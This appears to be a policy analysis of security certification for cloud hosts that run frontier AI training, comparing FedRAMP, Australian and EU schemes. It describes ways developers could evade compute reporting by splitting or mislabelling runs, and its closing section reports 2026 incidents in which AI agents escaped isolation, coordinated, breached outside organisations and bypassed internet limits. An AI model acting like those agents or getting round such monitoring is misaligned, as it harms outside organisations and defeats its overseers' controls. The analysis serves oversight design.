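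Kratos denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. FedRAMP thought Kratos should have challenged Microsoft more and put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which Kratos disagreed with. Coalfire did not respond to written questions. Microsoft says it knew of no private warnings. The GSA says the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict for auditors who meet professional standards.

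FedRAMP (2026) has rules to address incompetence and hidden interests among assessors, but a provider can still choose who assesses it. An assessor needs outside accreditation, with a yearly check and a full reassessment every two years. It may not assess a service within two years of advising on it. It must report foreign interests annually, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. A firm that loses FedRAMP's recognition twice can never regain it.

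The conflict could be worse for training hosts, because there are so few of them. An assessor with 50 ordinary cloud clients can afford to lose one, but a firm that specialises in large training clusters might depend on two or three. The authority could avoid this by appointing the assessor itself and charging the provider a fee. If it can recruit enough staff, it could also do the assessments itself, as Australia may.

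### Whether there are enough qualified assessors

FedRAMP has only about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million a year, according to ProPublica. Former staff say it has become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. The GSA disagrees, but an office of that size could not examine many training clusters in depth.

The number of recognised private firms also overstates the assessment capacity available. FedRAMP now requires each firm to complete at least two assessments every two years, a rule it said was aimed at companies that seek recognition without intending to assess anyone. A firm could meet the rule by assessing two ordinary software services, so meeting it is little evidence that the firm could test a training host.

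Assessing a high-security site requires people who can find malicious firmware in an accelerator, test radio shielding and imitate a foreign intelligence service. There seems to be no public count of people with these skills, but they are probably scarce, because many work for intelligence agencies or for the companies they would be assessing. They would also need to be vetted as strictly as the host's own staff, which takes time.

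The authority could borrow specialists from defence and intelligence agencies to form one small team that tests all the top-tier sites. It would have to stop providers from hiring team members straight afterwards. In 2025, Microsoft hired the Justice Department official who had approved GCC High. The company told ProPublica that there was "absolutely no connection" between the two decisions, but a waiting period would make such a denial easier to believe.

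## How long a certificate should last

An assessor's findings start to go out of date as soon as the assessment ends. A certification scheme can separately limit the age of the evidence (how long ago somebody last checked the service), the term of the certificate, and the life of the rulebook that the assessor used. A provider may therefore have two years left on a certificate based on last year's evidence, or fresh evidence that it meets rules the authority is about to replace.

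### The United States: deadlines for evidence

FedRAMP's rules do not appear to set an expiry date for certificates in Classes B to D. Each certificate remains in force while the provider performs its continuing duties, the most demanding of which is the yearly independent assessment. If one assessment has negative findings for a Rev5 control, FedRAMP requires the provider to include that control in the next assessment.

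Between assessments, the provider must send its agency customers a report every three months. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) requires the report to cover changes since the last one, changes planned for at least the next three months, vulnerabilities the provider has decided to accept, and any reportable incidents. Providers in Classes C and D must also hold a quarterly meeting to discuss the report, which is recommended but not required for Class B. Agencies must review each report to see whether the service still fits the risk they agreed to.

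The item on planned changes would be the most useful for training, because a host could list the runs it expects to start. But three months is longer than some runs last.

Class A has its own deadline because FedRAMP intends it to be temporary. In March 2026, FedRAMP announced that Class A holders would get two years, instead of one, to obtain a higher class. The final rule, FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026), requires only that a provider show within two years that it has scheduled an assessment for Class B, C or D, even if the assessment has not started.

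The two years begin when the service first appears on the public Marketplace, so a provider that takes eight months to reach Class A has 16 months left. If it misses the deadline, FedRAMP removes the listing until the provider shows that it has booked an assessment. Accepting a booking protects providers that are ready but can't find an available assessor. But the rule sets no latest date for the assessment, so a provider could presumably keep its listing by booking one far in the future.

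### Australia: declarations, reviews and an unclear renewal

Australian hosting certificates have no stated expiry date. For example, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Certificate of Hosting Certification* for the provider AUCloud lists the certified level and an identification number for each of five facilities, but no expiry date.

The Australian Department of Home Affairs requires an annual declaration and a biannual form listing the provider's contracts with government bodies for certified services. It says providers "may" face conditional and annual reviews, but doesn't commit to reviewing every provider each year. A version of the contract form for AI training could list the developers using the site and their planned training runs.

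Some kind of recertification seems to exist. The Department of Home Affairs' *Invitation to consultation* proposes to streamline "recertification processes" by aligning them with a revised Deed of Certification. If there is a fixed interval for recertification, it may be in the Deed, a contract that providers receive only after they register. Gliddon (2026) reported in *Government to strengthen security and governance rules for cloud, data hosting platforms* that in April the department opened a six-week consultation on the new Deed, for certified providers only.

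A separate time limit applies to the systems that agencies run on certified hosting. Vikash, an assessor under Australia's IRAP programme, explains in *IRAP and the Hosting Certification Framework* that a system handling PROTECTED data generally needs its own IRAP technical assessment, and a new one within 24 months. Australia sets a firm limit on how long evidence about a system's defences stays valid, but apparently sets none for the certificate that covers the host's owners and suppliers. The case for limiting both is stronger for training, because a change of owner can expose the weights just as a weak password can.

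### Europe: three years

The EU's Cybersecurity Act lets each certification scheme set its own maximum validity period. ENISA's draft cloud scheme proposed a renewable three-year period. France's SecNumCloud qualification also lasts up to three years, with surveillance audits during that time.

The French scheme could close to new applicants while some of its certificates are still valid. *EU Cloud Certification at an Impasse* (Eckhardt and Hoffmann, 2025) explains that a national scheme becomes ineffective once an EU scheme covers the same services. The Act lets certificates already issued under the national scheme run until they expire.

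### When the rulebook changes

Most FedRAMP certificates have no end date, but FedRAMP's *Public Preview of the Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) states that the current rules apply only until 31 December 2028, when a new set will replace them. FedRAMP has kept editing individual rules since the June launch, mostly to clarify them.

A new rulebook does not cancel existing certificates. The consultancy Aprio's *A Guide for Certified Cloud Service Providers CSPs Rev5 to FedRAMP 20x* (2026) tells providers that the change is "not a reauthorization event". Most of the new rules apply to an existing 20x provider from its first independent assessment that starts after 1 January 2027. A provider that starts its yearly assessment in December 2026 could therefore have until about December 2027 to comply. FedRAMP's grace period for the rules on finding and fixing vulnerabilities ends on a fixed date,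 7 March 2027.

FedRAMP promises to keep the older Rev5 certificates active until at least 31 December 2028, so a provider that applies on the last permitted day in June 2027 can count on less than 19 months of certification.

| Scheme | Age of evidence | Validity term | Life of rulebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP Classes B to D | Assessment every year, report every three months | No expiry date apparent; Rev5 active until at least the end of 2028 | Until the end of 2028 |
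| FedRAMP Class A | Outside audit from the past 12 months on application, then that audit's own schedule | Two years from first listing to schedule a higher-class assessment | Until the end of 2028 |
| Australia's Hosting Certification Framework | Annual declaration; reviews possible | No expiry date stated | No end date, but reform under way |
| Draft EU cloud scheme | Periodic checks | Three years, renewable | Never adopted |
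| France's SecNumCloud | Surveillance audits | Up to three years | Until an EU scheme replaces it |

Building requirements for training hosts should probably change less often than limits on outgoing data. Few companies would start on a shielded building if the wall specification might soon change. Data limits are easier to revise, and an authority might have to tighten them quickly if thieves found a better way to compress model weights.

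### The pace of AI

AI models change much faster than any of these schemes. A common measure of their progress is the length of the tasks they can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that this length was doubling about every four months. At that rate, it would increase eightfold over the life of a one-year certificate and 512-fold over a three-year one.

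The second figure deserves little trust. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, but 196 days since 2019. Over three years, the slower rate gives a 48-fold increase and the faster one about 5,000-fold. METR also considers its measurements unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, a length the best models had reached by spring 2026.

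The length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure how much security it needs. A model that can work on a spreadsheet for twice as long may be no more dangerous if stolen, while a modest improvement at breaking into networks could matter a great deal. Progress can even reduce the need to protect a particular set of weights, because a model released for free a year later may be at least as good. But attackers also get better tools, so defences that were adequate when an assessor tested them may fail a year later even if nothing at the site has changed.

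The pace of AI is therefore a reason to review the choice of tier more often than the quality of the provider's defenses, but it doesn't determine how many months a certificate should last.

### How quickly a certificate becomes inaccurate

A simple model shows how the validity term affects accuracy. Suppose that material changes, meaning those that make the certificate wrong in some important respect, arrive at random at an average rate of r a year. The chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). Averaging this over a term of T years gives the share of the term during which the certificate still describes the facts:

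average share = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

As an illustration, suppose important changes happen about twice a year, so r is 2. Nobody has measured the true rate for a training host. The authority may learn of some changes before the term ends because trigger events oblige the provider to report them. If it learns of a share q of the changes and corrects the certificate at once, only the remaining changes make the certificate inaccurate, and r falls to 2 × (1 − q).

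| Validity term | No changes caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 17% | 32% | 75% |
| One year | 43% | 63% | 91% |
| Three months | 79% | 88% | 98% |

Without reporting between renewals, a three-year certificate is wrong most of the time, and even a one-year certificate is wrong more than half the time. With good reporting, a three-year certificate is nearly as accurate as one renewed every three months without reporting. It would also be much cheaper, because quarterly renewal requires twelve assessments in three years instead of one. Quarterly renewal might not be possible if assessments took as long as Australia's.

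These figures generously assume that the authority acts at once. Suppose it catches 90% of changes but takes three months to deal with each, and the certificate counts as inaccurate in the meantime. The one-year figure then falls from 91% to about 62%, and the three-year figure from 75% to 49%. An authority this slow would gain more from hiring staff to handle reports than from cutting the term from three years to one.

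Real changes would be less random than the model assumes, tending to cluster around events such as the arrival of new chips or the start of reinforcement learning. A certificate is most likely to be wrong at these times, which is also when a thief has the most to gain. The model also counts every change equally, although a new cleaning contractor matters less than a new owner. It cannot determine the best term, but it shows that a scheme with weak reporting cannot safely issue long certificates.

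### A calendar date or the end of a run

A certificate could expire on a calendar date, as in Europe, or when a training run or one of its stages ends. A calendar date suits the host because the building, guards and management plane stay in place between runs, and a provider with several customers can't sensibly renew its certificate whenever one of them finishes a run. Everyone also knows the date in advance. But the date isn't tied to the developer's work, so it may fall in the middle of a run.

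The choice of tier depends on the particular model, so it makes sense for that approval to expire when the training run ends. The end of pre-training is a good time to review the tier, because the developer can test a nearly finished model before reinforcement learning adds new abilities, though the stages may overlap. The developer also controls when a run ends, so it could call every later round of training a continuation and keep the same approval for years. The checkpoints stay on the host's disks after training stops, so the duty to protect them has to continue until the developer deletes or moves them.

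These problems suggest using two documents. The host would hold a certificate for the site that lasts up to three years, with a yearly assessment and reports in between. Each run would need a separate approval to use the site at a particular tier, which would expire at the end of a stage or after six months, whichever came first. No existing scheme works this way, and the six-month limit is a judgement. It would let many runs of several weeks finish without interruption while preventing a developer from extending a run indefinitely.

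### When a certificate would lapse during a run

The easiest way to keep a certificate from expiring during a training run is for the authority to check beforehand that it will outlast the planned finish by a comfortable margin, since hardware failures often cause delays. If it won't, the provider should renew it before starting the run. Where assessments are as slow as Australia's, that means applying at least six months before the expiry date.

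Some training runs will still outlast the certificate. Suppose a provider's certificate expires on 30 June and a developer plans to train from March to May. The provider applies for renewal in December, but the authority is late in deciding, and faulty chips delay the end of the run until August. Ordering the developer to stop on 30 June would be expensive and would do very little to protect the weights, because they would still be on the provider's disks and a thief could copy them just as easily from an idle cluster.

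If the provider applied on time and the authority knows of no serious weakness, a short extension is sensible. FedRAMP's rule for Class A also allows for providers waiting for an assessor, but a training host's extension should have a firm end date, perhaps 60 days later. During that time, the developer could finish the approved run but not enlarge it or start another. The authority should grant only one extension. Otherwise, a host that agencies or developers depend on could operate indefinitely without passing an assessment.

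If the provider applied late or the assessor has found a serious weakness, the run should pause. The developer would save and encrypt one checkpoint and delete the spare copies, and the provider would cut off the cluster's outside connections. The guards, logging and incident reporting would have to continue after the certificate lapsed, because otherwise the provider's duties would end just when the authority had most reason to worry about the weights. Moving the run to another site might be better in the long term, but it would take time and create another opportunity for theft.

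A provider might also give up its certificate. FedRAMP recommends at least 120 days' notice before a provider cancels or moves to a lower class. That would be enough time for many training runs to finish, but it is only a recommendation. A developer should put the notice period in its contract, along with a promise that the provider will keep protecting the checkpoints until they have left the site.

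## How the certifying authority learns what a run is producing

The right tier for a training run depends on what the model can do, which the company that holds the hosting certificate can't easily find out. Australia's Hosting Certification Framework notes that ordinary hosting providers typically know nothing about the type or sensitivity of the data they hold. That rarely matters for government records, because the agency that owns them knows. With a frontier model, the developer knows most, but it would also have to pay for a higher tier. None of the certification schemes described so far requires the developer to tell the certifying authority anything.

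### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues used published privacy policies and six interviews with commercial providers to work out what a provider can learn about its customers' work.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names, addresses, payment details | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
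| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| Machine readings | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | Partly, but the work probably slows down |
| The work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

Providers generally promise not to look at a customer's work unless maintenance or the law requires it. A provider can therefore know how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without knowing whether the resulting model can break into a company's network. Someone would have to test the model to find that out, because reading the code would not reveal it.

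### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues proposed that providers act as intermediaries between regulators and developers, much as banks do under money-laundering rules. Providers would have four roles. As a securer, the provider would protect the model and the machines. As a record keeper, it would record how much computing power each customer uses. As a verifier, it would check who its customers are and whether their work matches what they declared. As an enforcer, it would refuse or cut off customers who break the rules.

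Most records would stay with the provider unless a government had legal grounds to ask for them, but a very large training run could trigger an automatic report. The provider might also withhold the chips until the developer proved that it had notified the government. A hosting certificate could easily include that condition, because an assessor would only have to check that each large run had a receipt.

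The scheme works less well when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, as they often are in frontier AI. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that both would then gain from false reports. They suggest more outside scrutiny, whistleblower protections, and possibly limits on the partnerships themselves. They also want governments to inspect the providers and perhaps license them.

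The United States adopted part of this idea and then dropped it. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and it told the Commerce Department to make providers report foreign customers who trained such models. The department proposed rules for providers in early 2024 but does not appear to have finished them. The order lasted until January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*). California and New York have since required developers, but not hosts, to report. Researchers have made more progress than governments, particularly in detecting runs that a developer has divided or disguised.

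### Counting the computation

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used. The simplest method needs only the rental records and an assumption about how busy the chips were. For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and achieving 40% of that speed in practice:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second

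4 × 10^19 × 86,400 seconds = about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day

The cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws, in about 29 days.

The 40% is the weakest part of the estimate. At 30% the cluster would need 39 days, and at 50% only 23. Even if the chips ran constantly at full speed, which they can't, it would need more than 11 days. A provider with only billing records can therefore rule out a crossing in the first 11 days, but has to guess after that.

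A chip's speed is also uncertain, because many accelerators do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that at least one developer has trained a large model in an 8-bit format. Direct readings of how busy the chips are would reduce both uncertainties, and some providers already collect them.

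Even with perfect readings, the total is only an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have used the same chips for dozens of small experiments or to answer questions from the public.

### Splitting or mislabelling a run

A developer can keep each provider's count low by switching providers partway through a run. It could train on the example cluster for 20 days, using about 7 × 10^25 operations, then move the checkpoint to a similar cluster at another provider for 20 more days. The model would have used 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but neither provider would have counted 10^26. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) consider this the easiest and cheapest form of evasion because the technical work hardly changes.

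Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers estimate how fast a customer is computing as well as the total amount of computation. Reaching 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on the example hardware, so a developer would need about 29,000 chips running at once to finish in 100 days. A provider that saw a customer using 29,000 chips for 20 days could report it before the total reached the threshold.

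This method is less effective if the developer trains at several providers at once. Until recently that was hardly practical, because the chips in a cluster exchange updates constantly. But the machines that trained *INTELLECT-1* over the internet needed to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Nobody knows how well such methods work for frontier models. In the experiments that Seferis and Fist reviewed, researchers trained models of up to about a billion weights on four servers with eight accelerators each.

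Splitting a run in this way also weakens security. Each site normally holds a full copy of the weights, so a developer that used four providers to avoid a high tier would give thieves four lightly guarded places to steal them from.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a run among providers to evade the threshold becomes difficult if the threshold is just above the computation used for current models. The next generation usually needs about ten times as much, so a developer would have to divide the run among more than ten providers, and few companies have clusters that large. The argument is weaker for a run only slightly above the threshold. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer could divide a run of 2 × 10^26 among three providers and keep each share below it.

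Seferis and Fist's remedy is to combine the providers' records. Each provider would verify its customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, which would look for jobs that belong together. A 2023 proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, similarly recommended that providers share information and that a government team carry out spot checks in case one developer was posing as several customers.

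After analyzing possible evasion methods, Seferis and Fist conclude that detection is probably feasible. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that a developer wants its model within about 18 months. Preventing evasion altogether is unrealistic, so they aim to make an evader's training take at least three years in total, by which time the model would be out of date. The method depends on the sharing of reports, which they acknowledge is only partly in place.

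The definition of a large job could also miss a run that is spread over time and across providers. A developer could reach 10^26 operations in 18 months with about 5,300 of the example chips, or roughly 1,060 at each of five providers. To detect such a run, providers would have to report many customers who are doing nothing unusual.

Mislabelling a training run is simpler still. The developer tells the provider that it is running a finished model for users, or forecasting the weather, so the provider counts the operations correctly but doesn't add them to any training total.

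### Recognising training from the outside

Detecting a mislabelled run means working out from physical readings what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* advises against relying on the precision of the numbers used in the chips' calculations, since training doesn't always use higher precision than running a finished model does. Constant changes to the weights in a chip's memory would be a better sign of training, but developing a system to monitor them could take up to three years.

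Rahman and Tajdari tried a cheaper method, recording nine basic readings once a second, including power use, temperature and memory use, during about 1,400 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Many of these were training runs that the researchers had disguised. Their software distinguished training from other work about 98% of the time. When someone who knew how an earlier version of the software worked created new disguises, it detected only 43% to 87% of them. The largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, so the results may not hold for a cluster of tens of thousands.

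Even 98% accuracy would produce many false alarms, because secret training runs are presumably rare. The software wrongly identified other work as training about 3% of the time. If a provider had 1,000 large jobs and ten were secret training runs, the software would flag about 30 other jobs along with nearly all of the ten secret runs, so about three-quarters of the flagged jobs would be innocent. A flag is therefore a good reason to ask a customer for an explanation, but not to cut off its service. Heim and colleagues had the same worry about earlier software that was right 95% of the time. They suggest asking customers to declare what they are doing, then following up when the readings don't match.

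The readings must also be genuine. A provider can take them from a tenant's machines without much risk of tampering, but a developer that owns its data centre could falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need tamper-resistant hardware in that case.

A power meter outside the owner's control might avoid the problem. During training, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging updates, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, used this rhythm to detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. An operator could disguise a run some of the time, but in small-scale tests the most effective disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. The researchers had no measurements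 from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

Later training stages could be harder to recognise. In reinforcement learning, the chips spend much of their time running the model on tasks, which presumably resembles ordinary use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and running a model may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

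These methods mainly help a certifying authority find undeclared training runs, especially at hosts with a low-tier certificate or none. If the developer has declared the run, the authority already knows that training is under way, and no meter can measure how dangerous the model has become.

### Notification under the EU AI Act

The EU already requires developers to report large models. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer (which the Act calls a "provider") must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the condition if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must include information showing that the condition is or will be met, and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the developer doesn't notify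 the Commission, the Commission can still classify the model as posing systemic risk.

The example cluster would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations on the third day. If the two-week notification period started only then, the run could have used nearly six times that amount by the time the notice arrived. But the developer should know the planned total, so the period will usually start before training does.

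The Commission learns from the notice that a large model exists or is coming, but the developer doesn't have to send test results as training proceeds. The Act requires the developer to keep documentation of its training, testing and evaluation results, which the Commission's AI Office can request. The host has no reporting duty unless it is also the developer.

California's SB 53 comes closer to what a certifying authority would need, because it covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using such models internally. The summaries are due every three months by default, but some runs finish sooner.

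### Who should report the model's capabilities

Test results could reach the certifying authority through the provider, directly from the developer, or from an independent evaluator. No certification scheme uses any of these routes for AI models yet, so comparing the routes is a matter of judgement.

The quickest option would be for the developer to report to its cloud provider. The two companies' engineers already work together, and a contract could require the developer to pass on a worrying result within a day. But the provider may be a competitor. Heim and colleagues note that Anthropic has partnerships with both Amazon and Google, and Google trains frontier models of its own. A provider that can't offer the higher tier also has a reason not to tell the authority, because it would lose the customer.

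If the developer reports directly to the authority, its competitors need not see the results, and the authority can compare reports from different companies. How soon the authority learns the results depends on the deadline in the rules and on whether it has staff who understand the tests. The main weakness is underreporting, since the developer decides which tests to run, when to run them and how hard to try. Penalties would discourage the developer from lying about a score, but they work less well when it never ran the test. Whistleblower protection would help here too, because an employee who knew about the omission might be the only person who could reveal it.

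An independent evaluator has less reason than the developer to understate the danger, provided that the authority chooses and pays it. But the evaluator needs time to learn how to bring out an unfamiliar model's full abilities, and the developer may have trained several newer checkpoints before the evaluation ends. Independent evaluation also exposes a secret model to more people. Evaluators can reduce that risk by working on site, through a connection that lets them question the model but not copy it.

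The authority should probably require prompt reports from the developer and have evaluators test some checkpoints at short notice. The provider needs to know only which tier the run requires. Giving it the scores too would increase the risk of a leak without helping it guard the building.

Evaluation results need their own protection, because a thief could use them to choose which checkpoint to steal and perhaps to learn how to bring out its dangerous abilities. Limiting what the provider learns helps only up to a point, because its staff will notice when security increases. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers use customer codes instead of names in their reports on large jobs. But there are so few frontier developers that anyone who saw a report on a job using 100,000 chips could probably guess the customer.

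Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, partly to avoid conflicts over privacy law. If a European developer trained a model with an American provider, the report would go to the developer's government, and an American certifying authority would see it only if the two governments agreed to share it.

### Checking a claim without seeing the weights

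An authority might be able to verify a developer's test results without anyone outside the company handling the model. The method relies on confidential computing and would work roughly as follows:

1. The authority supplies a test program, and the developer loads a checkpoint into the protected area of the chip.
2. The chip runs the test and produces a signed statement containing the score and the cryptographic hashes (the short fingerprints) of the program and the checkpoint.
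3. The authority checks the signature against a key that the chip maker vouches for.

The authority then knows that its own program produced that score on that checkpoint. If the test questions also stay encrypted, the developer can't train the model on them.

A dishonest developer could submit a weak checkpoint and hide a stronger one. To prevent this, the authority could require a log with an entry for every checkpoint, recording its hash, the time and the computation used so far. Each entry would also include the hash of the previous entry. If the developer regularly sent the authority the latest hash, it couldn't later change or remove an old entry without making the log inconsistent with the hashes the authority had received. The authority could then choose which checkpoint to test.

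The provider's count would help show whether the log was complete. If the provider counted 10^26 operations and the log accounted for only 7 × 10^25, the developer would have to explain the other 3 × 10^25. The gap might have an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments, or it might come from a second model that the developer never logged. This check works only for computation at providers that report to the authority, so it depends on solving the problem of split runs.

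The signature also doesn't show whether the test was well designed. If the authority's program gives the model poor tools, the score will be genuine but too low, so the authority would still need skilled evaluators to design the tests.

The technology is not ready for this use. Heim and colleagues said in 2024 that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial operation, and current chips still have gaps in their protection. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate of two to four years to build the necessary features into chips and servers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly considers it possible to check compliance with international agreements within a few years if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes would require special verification hardware in data centres, and a separate data centre that all sides had inspected and trusted to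 run the confidential checks. A certification scheme that started before the technology was ready would have to send evaluators to the site.

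## Events that reopen a certificate

Between assessments, a certifying authority depends mostly on trigger events. When one occurs, the provider must notify the authority, seek approval or go through another assessment before the certificate expires. Existing triggers mostly concern changes in the host, so a scheme for training would also need triggers that cover the training run itself.

### How FedRAMP sorts changes

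FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires providers in Classes B to D to sort every possible change by asking these questions in order:

1. Is the change significant, meaning likely to substantively affect the system's security or privacy? If not, the notice rules don't apply.
2. Would it change the certification class of the whole service? If so, the provider needs a new assessment.
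3. Is it routine and recurring? If so, the provider should not send a formal notice.
4. Is it transformative, meaning that it brings substantive new risks that someone must assess in depth? If so, the provider must give notice before and after.
5. Any other significant change is adaptive, and the provider must give notice afterwards.

Routine changes are ones staff make as part of their normal duties, without executive approval or a major effect on availability. Adaptive changes, such as swapping one managed database for a similar one, take some planning but need little revision of the security plans. FedRAMP deliberately made this category wide and expects most changes that don't happen regularly to fall into it. Transformative changes are rare and include replacing the management plane or moving large amounts of agency data to another data centre. A small service may go years without one,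 while the largest providers may make several a year.

| Type of change | Notice before it starts | Notice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | None | None |
| Adaptive | None | Within 10 business days of finishing |
| Transformative | Initial plans at least 30 business days ahead, final plans at least 10 | Within 5 business days of finishing, and within 5 of completing verification |
| Change of class | New assessment | Not applicable |

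A provider that moves to a lower class also needs a new certification, according to *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, a page by the compliance firm Schellman.

Thirty business days is six weeks, in which the example cluster of 100,000 accelerators could perform about 1.5 × 10^26 operations, enough to pass the threshold in the American state laws. Six weeks' notice is practical for work on the building or the management plane, but it would delay almost any decision about the training run.

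The provider decides how to categorize each change. A notice must explain that choice, include the provider's analysis of the security impact, and name the person who approved the change. The provider must also keep records of how it categorized its changes, but FedRAMP sees them only if it asks. A provider that wrongly called a change routine would send no notice, so nobody outside the company would have a particular reason to ask.

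### From approval to notice

FedRAMP used to require a provider to give 30 days' notice and request approval before a significant change, and an agency could suspend or revoke its authorisation if the provider didn't ask. Even adding or removing a security control could count as significant. In April 2025, FedRAMP proposed to let providers make many changes without prior approval, because the old process was slow and burdensome.

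Cloud providers currently notify agencies of upcoming changes without asking for their permission. An agency that dislikes the plan can stop using the service. That check doesn't exist for a host whose only customers are private developers.

FedRAMP has kept one exception, under which it may require a provider to delay significant changes or get advance approval for them as a condition of a corrective action plan "or other agreement". The rule doesn't say what other agreements might qualify. A host could presumably sign one before accepting a frontier training run, which would let the authority veto a few dangerous changes without restoring the old process for everyone.

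During an emergency or incident, a provider may make even a transformative change first, then send the notices and complete the assessment afterwards. A training host would need the same freedom, because a provider that finds an intruder in its management plane shouldn't have to wait six weeks to replace the compromised plane. But the rule sets no deadline for the late notices and assessment, and a developer in a hurry might describe any hardware failure as an emergency. An authority for training hosts could require the notices within two business days and the assessment within 20.

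### Australia's Relevant Change

The Australian Department of Home Affairs uses a single category, the Relevant Change, for events that may adversely affect the Commonwealth. Besides the changes of board, owner, security procedures and land mentioned earlier, it covers changes of managers, other personnel, subcontractors, strategic direction and operations, as well as lease transfers. Providers must report "potential or upcoming" changes, so the duty can begin while a sale is still under discussion.

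It is less clear whether the provider must then wait for approval. The department's published steps require a report but mention neither approval nor a number of days. The Deed of Certification may require the provider to wait, and the government can in any case set conditions on the ownership of Strategic providers. The Deed's terms may also differ between providers, since Gliddon reports that the government wants to standardise it. The Department of Home Affairs' *Hosting Certification Framework Invitation to Consultation* (2025) also promises better incident reporting and graduated penalties.

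In Australia, a provider that sells the land under a data centre to a property fund and leases it back has made a Relevant Change if the sale may harm the Commonwealth. FedRAMP's examples of significant changes don't mention land or owners, so a US provider might reasonably decide that the same sale isn't one. If the US provider replaced its management plane, FedRAMP would require six weeks' notice. An Australian provider doing the same would have to decide for itself whether its new "security measures or procedures" might harm the Commonwealth.

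A scheme for training hosts could take its list of ownership events from Australia and its timetable from FedRAMP. Australia's wording on personnel changes is too broad to copy, because somebody joins or leaves a large provider every day. A list of specific roles would be enough, such as the head of security and anyone who can approve access to the weights.

### How a run can grow without a notice

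Suppose a provider with a Class C certificate hosts a training run on 20,000 chips. Over four months it adds another 80,000, a few thousand at a time. FedRAMP lists adding capacity to meet demand as a routine change, so the provider sends no notice. The developer then moves on to reinforcement learning and asks for internet access for the cluster. FedRAMP also lists updating firewall rules as a routine change.

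Finally, the provider adds the finished model to an AI service that agencies already use. Under FedRAMP's examples, this is an adaptive change if it doesn't expose agency data to any new service. The first formal notice could therefore arrive two weeks after the model went into use. By then, the training run would have grown fivefold and the model would have learned to act on the internet.

A strict assessor might object that a fivefold expansion is not routine. The provider would then probably call it adaptive and still give notice only after finishing. A new building would be harder to describe as ordinary capacity. But none of these rules apply if the cluster is outside the certificate's boundary, as it is when it holds no agency data and shares no systems with machines that do. FedRAMP designed the rules to let providers improve their services without constant interruptions, and they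 seem sensible for that purpose.

FedRAMP also counts an increase in the security category of one service that handles agency data as transformative, and this is its closest example to a model becoming more dangerous. An authority could write a similar rule for a training run whose weights would now do more harm if stolen or leaked. It couldn't keep the advance notice period, because a developer discovers a new ability after the model already has it, whereas a provider plans a change such as a new management plane.

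FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) is a better model for events that somebody discovers. A Class C provider must make its first report of a serious incident within one hour. If the provider doesn't promptly rate an incident's severity, it must treat the incident as the most severe kind. That default would be useful in AI training, where the people closest to an event may not understand it for days.

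### The agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents being tested for hacking ability at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated but had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

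On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models use tools. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, 2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer.

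Besides OpenAI, Anthropic was also affected. At the end of July, it disclosed that its Claude models had breached three organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

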